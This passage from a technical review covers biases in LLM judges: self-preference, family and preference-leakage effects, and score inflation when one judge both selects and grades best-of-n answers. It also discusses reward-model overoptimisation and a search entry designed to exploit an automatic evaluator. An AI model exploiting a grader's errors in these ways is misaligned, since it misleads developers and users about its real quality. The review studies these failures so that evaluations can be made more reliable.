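| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 62.0% | +2.22 | −0.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 47.5% | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7% | 56.0% | +1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | 50.5% | +0.65 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8% | 47.1% | +0.68 | +0.55 |
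| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 19.8% | +0.73 | +0.64 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 14.2% | +0.32 | 0.00 |

Opus picked its own answers most often, but the other judges also liked them, so counting wins alone doesn't show that Opus is the most biased judge. The other judges put Sol's answers ahead of competitors' less than half the time. Qwen 3.5 122B rarely picked its own answers, but still picked them more often than the other judges did.

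### Comparing judges on the same answer

Ansari and colleagues' main measure keeps the answer fixed and changes the judge. If *r*ₖⱼ is the position that judge *k* gives model *j*'s answer, and there are *J* judges, then

$$\text{rank bias}_j = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{k \neq j} r_{kj} - r_{jj}$$

A positive value means the model ranks its own answer closer to first than the other judges do. The answer's quality cancels out because every judge ranks the same text. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 positions on average.

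This average slightly overstates the shift, because a judge that moves its own answer up pushes the others down, which worsens the positions those answers get from outside judges. With eight judges, this inflates the average by a factor of 8/7, so the actual shift is about 1.07 positions.

Rank bias also depends on where the other judges rank an answer. They put Opus's answers at about position 2.0 on average, so Opus could raise them by 1.0 at most, and it raised them by 0.97. They ranked Sol's answers in the middle of the list, where a small preference can move an answer past several close competitors. Sol's bias distorts the ranking more than Opus's, but Sol's underlying preference may not be stronger.

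The score bias makes the same comparison with rubric scores, and it sometimes points the other way. Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 positions higher than the other judges did but scored them 0.75 points lower. In terms of severity, *c*, and judge-by-system interaction, *d*, the score bias is

$$s_{jj} - \bar{s}_{\text{others}} = (c_j - \bar{c}_{\text{others}}) + (d_{jj} - \bar{d}_{\text{others}})$$

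A harsh judge can favour itself and still give its own answers low scores. A developer who has only scores should subtract each judge's average across all systems from that judge's scores before comparing judges.

In a second test, the models played doctors in 200 simulated consultations. The rank bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 positions depending on conversation length, and it remained when Ansari and colleagues put the judges' scores on a common scale. Qwen 3.5 122B fell from first place after two turns to last after eight, and its win rate under its own judging fell from 72.6% to 29.9%. Its rank bias stayed positive throughout, so most of the fall reflected worse answers.

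The other judges' scores are only a proxy for quality, and physicians had not finished reviewing the answers. A judge that rates its own answer correctly will also show a positive bias if the other seven underrate that answer.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead looks at answers of about equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers of 20 other models to 100 requests, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25 points out of ten. Each of the 20 models compared its own answers with equal ones in both orders, and Yang and colleagues counted how often it chose its own answer both times. They subtracted a baseline from this rate, which was how often the same judge chose a designated answer when neither was its own. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1% of the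 time, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 19.3% of the time, against a baseline of 42.2%. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three showed no clear bias.

The negative results need caution. If GPT-5 and Gemini overrate a model's answers, the competing answers they rate as equal are actually better, and the model will seem biased against itself when it correctly picks them. The two scorers differed by an average of 0.54 points per answer, more than twice the margin for calling two answers equal. The baseline also corrects less than Yang and colleagues intend. Each outside answer is the designated one in turn, so the baseline equals half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. It adjusts for position bias but not for a judge's general preference for a style that its own answers share.

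### Comparing with human votes and correct answers

Human votes provide a standard independent of the models and account for quality as users see it. An analysis published on 30 September 2026 by Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, found that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. For example, if people chose a model's answers in 40% of battles, a judge with that bias would choose its own in 68%. A gap between judge and voters may not be self-preference, however, because judges also disagree with voters about other companies' systems, as GPT-6 Luna did in Han and Kim's study. To indicate self-preference, the gap should be larger on the judge's own answers than on other models' answers.

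Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) argue in *Play Favorites* that earlier studies often wrongly assumed that LLM and human ratings follow the same distribution. Under that assumption, a judge that gives every system an 8 where people give a 6 looks biased toward itself.

Questions with a known correct answer provide an objective check on whether a judge is right to prefer its own answer. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their answers with those of seven others on mathematics, general knowledge and programming. In pairs where exactly one answer was correct, they call a judge's choice of its own answer *legitimate* if that answer was correct and *harmful* if it was not. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a mathematics problem, the choice was legitimate 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was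 wrong and the other was right, it chose its own 86% of the time.

These percentages have different denominators. Suppose a model gives the correct answer in 95 of 100 such pairs and always votes for itself without reading anything. Its votes for itself are legitimate 95% of the time, but its harmful rate is 100%. A high legitimate share mostly reflects how well the model answers questions rather than how well it judges.

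Chen and colleagues also found that models that answer better judge better, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 across the three tasks. Part of this correlation comes from the test's design, because every pair includes the judge's own answer. The model that always votes for itself would score 95% as a judge, and a weaker model that did the same would score lower.

### A control group for wrong answers

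A judge can have a high harmful rate without favouring itself. A model that got a problem wrong may not know enough to recognise the right answer, and may accept a wrong one from any source. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by adding a control group to four earlier experiments.

They took questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong, or worse than a reference answer from another model, and recorded the probability that the judge voted for its own answer. Then they found other models whose answers to the same question had also lost to that reference, and had the judge compare those answers with it. If *s* is the probability of a vote against the reference answer *R* on question *x*, the self-preference that remains is

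$$\Delta(x) = s(x, \text{own answer}, R) - s(x, \text{another model's losing answer}, R)$$

The two comparisons have the same question and the same right choice. What changes is whether the judge wrote the losing answer.

| Judge and task | Votes for its own losing answer | Votes for others' losing answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
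| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 35.5% | 35.2% | +0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, general knowledge | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 |
| GPT-4, CNN news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

Roytburg and colleagues attribute an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty on hard questions. About half of the results lost statistical significance.

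The 89.6% matches a plain average of the published results from 50 experiments, excluding the four on news summaries. A judge that chose other models' losing answers more often than its own, like Llama 3.2 3B, counts as a reduction of more than 100% in this average and offsets bias elsewhere. Capping such reductions at 100% lowers the average to about 85%.

The remaining bias also varies between models, which the average doesn't show. On general knowledge, the difference for the Qwen2.5 models grew with size, from 2.8 points for the smallest to 19.3 for the largest. This matters because developers are more likely to use large models as judges. But large models make few mistakes, so the estimates for them are rough. Qwen2.5-72B's figure in mathematics, for example, is based on only 20 wrong answers.

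When another model's answer is wrong in a different way, the judge may favour its own answer because it believes its own mistake. To check for this, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis with control answers that contained the same mistake, and got similar but noisier results. On open-ended tasks they had no correct answers to compare against, so they relied on other LLMs to decide which response was worse, and any errors in those labels affect the results.

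Even a judge with no remaining self-preference by this measure can overrate its own model. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and one of them is also the judge. It accepts every correct answer, half of the wrong answers to questions it got wrong itself, and a tenth of the wrong answers to other questions. It therefore accepts 10 of its own 20 wrong answers and gives itself a score of 90. If only 10 of the other model's 20 wrong answers are to questions the judge also got wrong, the judge accepts 5 of those and 1 of the rest, for a score of 86. A comparison with the control group would show no self-preference, because the judge treats all wrong answers to a given question alike, but its own model would still have a false four-point lead on the leaderboard.

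### Recognition, familiar style and shared training

The idea that judges favour their own answers because they recognise them comes from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). The paper found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 had some ability to tell their own texts from those of people and other models. When the researchers fine-tuned models to change how well they recognised their own texts, self-preference rose linearly with recognition. This is better evidence for the idea than a correlation between models that hadn't been fine-tuned. On the news summaries in Roytburg and colleagues' study, which come from a repetition of the 2024 experiments, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured other models' inferior summaries over their own. That casts doubt on the bias measured in models without fine-tuning, but does not address the fine-tuning result.

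Judges can recognise their own answers without seeing model names. When Ansari and colleagues labelled the answers to 200 questions with the names of the models that wrote them, the average rank bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions.

A judge may also favour text merely because it is familiar. *Family-conditioned preference* is a judge's extra support for answers from another model in its own family, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports it for every family tested. No judge in that study saw its own answers, so the preference cannot come from a judge recognising its exact output. When the analysis controlled for the probability that the judge's own model assigned to each answer's text, the coefficient for family fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. Familiar wording seems to explain much of the preference, although the statistical adjustment does not prove causation.

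Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. They caution that this average includes each model's judgment of itself. Combining it with the average rank bias of 1.22, which counts the related model among the outside judges, gives separate estimates for a judge's own answers and its relative's. If both averages weight all judges equally, a judge ranked its own answers about 1.4 positions higher than other families' judges did, and its relative's answers about 1.2 positions higher. Most of a judge's preference for its own answers would then extend to its relative's answers.

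Shared training data can create such a preference between models from different companies. Developers often train new models on text generated by a stronger model. A judge related to that stronger model can favour the new one, a bias called *preference leakage*. *Preference Leakage* (2025) examines three relationships: the judge and the generator are the same model, one inherits from the other, or both belong to the same family. The bias grew with the closeness of the relationship and with the share of generated text in the new model's training data.

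A simpler explanation is that the judge agrees with the answer. As noted in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the 2024 paper, judging an answer implicitly requires answering the question again. Two runs of one model tend to reach the same conclusion, so each will mark the other's answer correct even if it doesn't recognise that answer as its own.

### Disguising who wrote an answer

Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to separate style from agreement. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long texts and explained their choices, then judged pairs in which one answer was correct. Among the pairs where the judge's own answer was wrong, choosing that answer correlated with the judge identifying it as its own (r = 0.63). The correlation could arise without recognition, because a model asked which answer it wrote may pick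 the one it agrees with.

The next test replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. This reduced both recognition and harmful self-preference, especially in the larger models. Human raters judged the two versions equal in quality, which suggests that the drop was not due to worse answers. The judges' verdicts also shifted more when the altered answer was their own than when it came from another model.

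Differences in style don't fully explain the bias. When Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase the competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own wording, recognition and harmful self-preference increased. Without a difference in style, the judges apparently chose the answer whose content they agreed with, which in these cases was wrong.

Small wording changes are therefore a partial remedy at best. They also have a drawback in open-ended evaluation, where users care about style and a rewritten answer is no longer the one the assistant gave. Hiding model names does no harm, but Ansari and colleagues' results suggest that it achieves little.

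Changing how the judge works has had mixed success. Chen and colleagues found that a judge showed less harmful self-preference when it wrote out its reasoning before the verdict. Roytburg and colleagues retested this with their control group and found no consistent benefit. The Qwen models often got worse. Yang and colleagues had the judge pick a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority as the verdict. This reduced the bias by an average of 31.5%, though the measure has the weaknesses described above.

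### Excluding related judges

The most direct remedy is to stop a judge from scoring its own model's answers. If the family preferences above are typical, the developer should exclude all judges from the assistant's model family. Preference leakage may require excluding more judges, but the developer can only do that if they know the assistant's training data.

Exclusion creates another problem, because different systems then face different judges. *CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models as emotional companions in English and Chinese, with judges from DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI. Judges favoured systems from their own company by 0.21 points in English and 0.28 in Chinese. The harshest and most lenient judges differed by 0.95 points in English and 0.61 in Chinese.

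To see what exclusion does, suppose the severities are −0.55 for the Anthropic judge, +0.15 for the DeepSeek judge and +0.40 for the OpenAI judge, a span of 0.95. Suppose also that no judge favours any system. The panel scores one system each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot, which has no judge on the panel.

| System | True quality | Average of all three judges | Average without its own company's judge |
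|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8.20 | 8.20 | 8.00 |
| Moonshot | 8.10 | 8.10 | 8.10 |
| Anthropic | 8.00 | 8.00 | 8.28 |

The ranking reverses because removing the harshest judge raises the average for Anthropic's system, and removing the most lenient lowers it for OpenAI's. When the severities of *k* judges add up to zero, removing judge *a* shifts a system's average by −*c*ₐ/(*k* − 1), here +0.275 for Anthropic's system. Keeping a judge that favours its own company by 0.21 points would have raised the average of three judges by only 0.07. Either error can matter on a close leaderboard such as *CompanionBench*, where the top three systems in English are within 0.06 points of one another.

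Liu and colleagues correct for this by fitting one quality value for each system and one severity value for each judge to all the scores at once. This works because the judges score some of the same systems. In the example, the three judges give Moonshot's system 7.55, 8.25 and 8.50, and each judge's offset is the difference between its score and the panel's average. Subtracting these offsets from the other systems' scores restores the true order.

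Liu and colleagues use every score in their fit, including those that judges give to their own company's systems. If no scores are missing, an ordinary least-squares fit of this kind ranks systems exactly as their plain averages do, so it dilutes self-preference without removing it. A developer can remove both problems by leaving out related judges' scores before fitting, as long as enough systems still have scores from several judges. The fit still assumes each judge is equally harsh to every system it scores. In *CompanionBench*, the Claude judge was stricter on Chinese open-weight models than on others, and the correction did not remove that difference.

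## Best-of-n selection and grading by the same judge

When the same judge selects answers in best-of-*n* and then grades them, it can inflate their scores, since it picked them partly because it overrated them. Excluding judges from the assistant's model family, a common remedy for self-preference, does not help, because the judge would favour the answers it picked even if people had written all of them.

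### How much of the gain is real

Suppose the judge gives an answer the score *S* = *Q* + *E*, where *Q* is the answer's quality, *E* is the judge's error, and the two are independent and normally distributed across the answers to a request. The judge's severity and the request's difficulty affect all *n* answers equally, so they don't affect which one is chosen.

Let *m* be the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.03 for 4 draws and 1.77 for 16. The picked answer's score then exceeds that of a single answer by *m* standard deviations of *S*, on average. An answer that scores one point above average is, on average, only var(*Q*)/var(*S*) points better. So

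$$\text{measured gain} = m\,\mathrm{sd}(S), \qquad \text{true gain} = \frac{m\,\mathrm{var}(Q)}{\mathrm{sd}(S)}, \qquad \text{inflation} = \frac{m\,\mathrm{var}(E)}{\mathrm{sd}(S)}$$

If quality and error both have a variance of 1, the standard deviation of *S* is √2, or about 1.41.

| Answers per request | *m* | Measured gain | True gain | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
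| 16 | 1.77 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Half of the measured gain is illusory in both rows. The illusory share, var(*E*)/var(*S*), does not depend on *n*, but the number of illusory points grows with *n*. The other half of the gain is real, so the developer has good reason to use the selector, and the only mistake would be to report the selector's score.

The inflation can differ between two assistants even when both use the same *n*. Suppose assistants X and Y give equally good answers before selection, with a quality variance of 1. The judge's errors have a variance of 1 on X's answers but only 0.25 on Y's. With 16 answers per request, selection raises the judge's scores by 2.50 for X and 1.97 for Y. The true gains are 1.25 and 1.58, so X ranks first even though Y's selected answers are better.

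### Scoring the picked answers again

Now let a second judge score the answers that the first one picked. Its errors have the same variance, and their correlation with the first judge's errors on the same answers is *r*. The second judge measures a gain of

$$\frac{m\,[\mathrm{var}(Q) + r\,\mathrm{var}(E)]}{\mathrm{sd}(S)}$$

For 16 answers and the same variances as in the table, this gives:

| Error correlation, *r* | Gain the second judge measures | Inflation that remains |
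|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.87 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 |

A judge swap removes only the part of the inflation that the two judges don't share, a fraction 1 − *r*. If the judges' errors on competing answers were as correlated as those Kohli measured in a classification task (0.39 on average), a swap would leave about two fifths of the inflation.

The difference between the two judges' gains therefore underestimates the inflation whenever *r* is positive. The comparison also requires both judges to use the scale in the same way, since a judge whose scores are spread half as widely will show half the gain. Dividing each judge's gain by the spread of its own scores among unselected answers to the same request makes the two gains comparable.

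Running the same judge again is like swapping in a very similar judge, because only the random part of the error changes. If stable bias accounts for 0.75 of the error variance and noise for 0.25, the errors of the two runs correlate at 0.75. The gain measured in the second run is 2.19, still 0.94 too high. Ayyagari's repeated runs showed that many judges have little noise to remove.

A developer can also reduce noise in the selection by averaging several scores for each answer. Landesberg's *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* tested this on 500 prompts. With one score per answer, the top score was tied on 99% of prompts, and averaging five scores cut that to 29%. Accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Rescoring just the top two answers when their first scores were close reached 51.0% accuracy with 7.7 judge calls per prompt instead of 20.

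### Rare large errors and tied scores

With normally distributed errors, the true gain keeps rising as *n* grows, though more and more slowly. It can fall instead if the judge's error distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that the judge occasionally makes very large errors. Suppose the judge also adds 10 points to 1% of answers because they contain a phrase unrelated to quality. At least one answer contains the phrase in 15% of requests with 16 answers each, and in 63% of requests with 100. When one does, the judge almost always picks an answer with the phrase. Going from 16 to 100 answers raises the measured gain from 3.5 to 7.8 points but lowers the true gain from 1.07 to 0.77.

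*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) compares the normal distribution with the scores of 8,192 answers to each of four prompts, using a model's "gold" scores as the measure of true quality. The scores departed systematically from the distribution, particularly in the tails, where best-of-*n* finds the answers it selects. The formulas are therefore more reliable for 4 or 16 answers than for thousands.

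Tied scores have a milder effect. When several answers share the top score, the system has to choose among them at random, which reduces both the measured and the true gain. If the judge gives most answers full marks, selection will produce almost no measured gain, because the scores can't go any higher.

### Over-optimisation of reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as selection gets stronger. They studied *reward models*, which learn from preference data to score each answer numerically. A "gold-standard" reward model replaced human labellers, and smaller proxy models learned from its labels. The proxies then selected answers, and the gold model graded them.

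The gold score's gain from best-of-*n* selection followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far selection has moved the submitted answers from the model's ordinary output. The distance *d* is 0.80 for 4 answers, 1.35 for 16 and 1.90 for 100. The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. Quality peaks at *d* = α/(2β). Further selection makes the answers worse even though the proxy's score keeps rising, which Gao and colleagues call *overoptimisation*. Training against a reward model produced a similar pattern with a different curve.

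In the normal model, *m* stays between 1.28 and 1.33 times *d* for every *n* from 2 to 1,000, so the true gain is nearly linear in *d* and β is close to zero. The downward bend must come from something the normal model leaves out, such as heavy tails or errors that depend on quality.

Both constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, which let Gao and colleagues predict the gold score. Larger assistants benefited less from optimisation, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores was about the same as for smaller ones. More preference data also helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the highest gold gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, which ranged from 600 to 300,000. In both papers another model stood in for true quality, so the constants may not carry over to an LLM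 judge and human users.

### Agreement across prompts and choice within a prompt

Best-of-n selection depends on how well the judge distinguishes between answers to the same prompt, but developers often check a judge by correlating its scores with reference labels over many prompts. Landesberg measured both on 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts with four answers each, which GPT-5 scored from 0 to 100. The correlation with the labels was 0.47 over all answers but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt.

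*Recovery* is the judge's improvement over a random pick, as a share of the improvement from perfect selection. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%. It picked the best of the four answers on 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for guessing.

The overall correlation is higher because some prompts get better answers than others from every model, and the judge and the labels largely agree on which ones. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. The two parts of the correlation work out as

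$$0.47 \approx \underbrace{0.41}_{\text{between prompts}} + \underbrace{\sqrt{0.26 \times 0.19}\times 0.27}_{\text{within prompts, }0.06}$$

A judge with the same average score for each prompt, but a random order within it, would still have an overall correlation of 0.41.

Under the normal model, if ρ is the correlation between score and quality within a prompt, the judge's picks gain *m*·ρ·sd(*Q*), while perfect selection gains *m*·sd(*Q*). The judge should therefore recover a fraction ρ of the gain from perfect selection. The results of Landesberg's comparison of five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts are close to this prediction.

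| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Under the same model, ρ² is the share of the judge's measured gain that reflects quality. When ρ is 0.70, that share is about half, as in the worked example above. When ρ is 0.27, it is about 7%, so if a developer let such a judge grade its own picks, almost all of the reported gain would come from the judge's errors.

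Some apparent improvements do not help selection. Rescaling the scores to match the labels raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average, but left recovery almost unchanged because it kept the answers in the same order. Adding a deliberately bad answer to each set raised GPT-5's overall correlation to 0.82 and its recovery to 67.2%, without making it better at separating the good answers. A selector should therefore be tested on alternatives as close in quality as those it will choose between in use.

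Comparing answers directly, instead of scoring them separately, had mixed results. With two answers to choose from, it raised GPT-5's recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%, in a test that included some easy pairs. With four answers and every pair compared, it lowered recovery from 26.2% to 12.3% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5. The last two figures come from only 40 prompts, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 79.8% and the 21.0% in the main test, so a developer should not expect a recovery figure from one set-up to hold in another.

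Landesberg uses the dataset's reference labels as given, so a judge that shares their errors will look better than it is. The four answers also came from different models or system prompts, while best-of-*n* normally samples one model repeatedly. A pilot sampled Llama 3.3 70B repeatedly on 24 prompts, with GPT-5.2 supplying the reference labels. GPT-4.1-mini's recovery was only 2.2%, but the sample is too small for a reliable estimate.

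In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) avoided disputable labels by making the worse candidates themselves. They took the records of AI research agents, which search for evidence and write reports, and had an LLM insert a single flaw into a copy, such as an unsupported claim or a misused tool. Two annotators checked that the flaw was in the copy and not in the original. A judge succeeded only if it scored the original strictly higher. Ties counted as failures, so a success rate below 50% does not mean that a judge did worse than guessing. The best success rates were 45.7% for flaws in reasoning, 54.5% for flaws in tool use and 47.5% for flaws in the final report.

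Accuracy dropped further when the judge had to find the original among four to seven flawed copies, especially for the agents' working steps. Some of that drop is expected, because a judge that picks the original over a single flawed copy 54.5% of the time would pick it over all of five copies only about 5% of the time if the comparisons were independent. Scoring single steps instead of the whole record raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on reasoning flaws from 37.1% to 55.7%. These results show how much a judge can miss when selecting, but Wang and colleagues did not test how it would grade its own picks.

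### One judge as ranker and grader in search

Information retrieval researchers have measured the effect of using the same judge for selection and grading. Their systems rank existing passages for a query instead of writing answers. Sorting passages by a judge's grades resembles best-of-*n* selection, except that the whole order counts, not just the top choice.

At the 2024 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly comparison of search systems, an LLM judge called Umbrela graded passages for relevance, and human assessors graded passages for some of the queries. In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) simulated what would have happened if every system had also used Umbrela to rank its passages. They re-sorted each system's passages by Umbrela's grades, then scored the new order with the same grades. The score, NDCG, runs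 from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant passages are nearer the top.

| Umbrela's ranking compared with the human one | Original systems | After re-sorting by Umbrela |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau, top 60 systems | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Pairs in the wrong order, top 60 | 8% | 18% |
| Kendall's tau, top 20 systems | 0.51 | 0.44 |

Twelve of the re-sorted systems scored above 0.95 with Umbrela's grades, but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human grades. Among the top five systems, tau was −0.40, so Umbrela reversed seven of the ten pairs. The human scores still rose after the re-sorting, as the formula for the true gain predicts.

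This is the extreme case, in which *r* is 1, because the selector and evaluator used the same grades. General leniency may also account for part of the gap between 0.95 and 0.72, since it would have raised Umbrela's scores before any re-sorting. Re-sorting also made the leading systems more alike, with human scores within 0.04 of one another, and people had graded passages for only 27 queries. Some pairs would therefore be hard for any evaluator to order, which may partly explain the extra misordered pairs.

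Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, also report that 18% of pairs were in the wrong order. They used the same TREC data, so their figure is not a second measurement. They call the general problem *circularity*, meaning that the evaluator's signal has leaked into the system it evaluates. This can happen unintentionally, for example when a developer trains a system on data that the evaluator helped to label.

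A system can benefit from an automatic evaluator without using its exact grades. Clarke and Dietz describe a TREC entry that its team designed to exploit the automatic evaluator, Umbrela. It pooled passages from 15 preliminary rankings and sorted them with GPT-4o, the model behind Umbrela, using different instructions from Umbrela's. The entry placed fifth under Umbrela's grades and 28th under human grades. The same team re-sorted the organisers' baseline with an LLM, which moved it from ninth to fourth place under human grades and from seventh to third under Umbrela's. Both entries used an LLM's relevance grades, but only the first ranked much higher under Umbrela's grades than under human ones.

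Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, separated a preference for a model's picks from a preference for its writing. The passages came from a collection that predates modern AI writing tools, so people had probably written nearly all of them. Gemini 1.5 Flash ranked the passages by comparing them in pairs. A second ranking, the *oracle*, was based on human relevance grades. The table gives the NDCG scores on the 2019 TREC queries.

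| Ranking | Human grades | Gemini 1.5 Flash as judge | Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Sorted by Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Sorted by human grades | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Both Gemini judges scored Flash's ranking above the oracle ranking. To test whether Flash's writing style explained this, Balog and colleagues had Flash rewrite the passages and had the Pro judge score the oracle ranking again. The ranking's score changed from 0.88 to 0.87 on the 2019 queries and from 0.82 to 0.83 on the 2020 queries. Neither change was statistically significant, so the Pro judge's preference for the related model's ranking does not appear to come from that model's writing style.

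However, the comparison with the oracle exaggerates the judges' bias. Human grades determined the oracle's order and then scored it, so the oracle benefits from the same circularity as Flash's ranking. Flash's ranking beat keyword search by 0.24 with human grades and by 0.27 with Flash as judge. This discrepancy is much smaller, although scores near 1 leave little room for inflation.

In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) turned eight ranking models from three families into judges. Each tended to score its own ranking highest, followed by those of its family. For example, the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions of RankLLaMA each put itself first and the other second. The formula predicts this pattern if errors are most correlated within a family. Two of the families also ranked each other well above the third, so a judge from a different family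 is not necessarily independent.

### Tests on assistants' answers

Search results give only indirect evidence about assistants, whose answers are harder to grade than the relevance of a passage. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports a direct test on programming problems. Judges chose among 16 answers per problem, from a pool of 1,920, without seeing a reference solution. Unit tests, which run the code and check its output, determined which answers were correct.

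The judge scored the selected answers higher than the test results justified, even though nobody had trained a model to raise its scores. This happened with judges from several model families. But changing the judges' instructions from lenient to strict could reverse the direction of the error, even with the same answers and test results.

Suppose an assistant answers correctly 40% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. With one answer per problem, the reported success rate is 54%, which is 14 points too high. With 16 answers per problem, the judge will nearly always accept at least one, so the reported rate is almost 100%, although only two thirds of the accepted answers are correct. A strict judge may instead reject all 16 answers to a problem when some of them are correct, which makes the reported rate too low.

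The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the share of correct answers therefore depends partly on how strict the judge is. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* also covers 300 complete, readable answers to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The judge's acceptance rate exceeded the share of correct answers by 14.3 percentage points with strict instructions and by 29.0 with lenient ones. These figures are for single answers, so they reflect leniency and not selection. A developer can isolate the effect of selection by measuring how the gap changes when the judge selects from 16 answers instead of grading only one.

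Having the judge commit to its own solution before grading the others improved all the judges that could solve the programming problems, and only those, with little further benefit above 8 billion parameters. It made the smallest Qwen3 judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, worse.

A program can check answers to coding and competition mathematics problems. For open-ended requests, people would have to provide the ground truth, and it remains uncertain how much using the same judge for selection and grading inflates scores.

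### Choosing among private variants

A developer can also select between whole systems by evaluating several unreleased variants of an assistant and publishing only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. Chatbot Arena uses human votes instead of an LLM judge, but the arithmetic is the same. If 27 variants were equally good, the highest score would be about two standard errors too high, on average.

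Fresh votes on the chosen variant would remove this inflation, because it comes from chance variation in the first votes. With an LLM judge, new questions remove only part of the inflation, because the developer may also have picked the variant whose style the judge overrates, and the judge will overrate that style on new questions too.

### Separating the selector from the evaluator

The evaluator should be a different model from the selector, preferably from another family, and should have no part in choosing answers, variants or training data. It will still share some of the selector's errors, and human labels can show how many. People grade the selected answer and one randomly chosen candidate for each request in a random sample, without knowing which is which. The average difference between the two grades estimates the true gain from selection. If the differences have a standard deviation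 of 1.5 points, 100 requests give a standard error of 0.15 points.

With the true gain, *G*, and the gains that the selector and the evaluator report, the developer can solve for the error correlation:

$$r = \frac{G_{\text{evaluator}} - G}{G_{\text{selector}} - G}$$

In the earlier example with 16 answers, gains of 2.50, 1.87 and 1.25 give an *r* of 0.5. The estimate assumes that people and both judges use the same scale, and it becomes unstable if the selector's gain is only slightly inflated.

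The human labels also have to be new. Labels that a developer has already used to choose answers or tune the selector favour the chosen answers, as they did the oracle ranking in Balog and colleagues' study. The University of New Hampshire's *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* argues that a separate LLM evaluator offers only temporary protection, since developers can build any judge or panel of judges into their systems. It proposes checking the judge against fresh human labels in every evaluation cycle, using the systems that compete in that cycle. The argument is strongest for public leaderboards, where entrants know the judge or can guess it. A developer with a private evaluator can keep it out of the system, although any errors it shares with the system's own judge remain. Hidden rubrics are a weaker safeguard because, as Dietz and colleagues point out, an LLM may be able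 to guess them.

A published score should come with the value of *n*, the selector's model and prompt, the rule for ties and the number of variants the developer tried. It should also come with the score for a single unselected answer, so that readers can tell the assistant's own quality from the effect of selection. Reporting the selector's and the evaluator's gains at several values of *n* also helps. In the normal model, both gains grow in the same proportion. If the selector's gain keeps growing while the evaluator's levels off or falls, either the evaluator has reached the top of its scale or the system has begun to find answers that only the selector overrates.

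## What happens when an assistant is trained or tuned to please a judge

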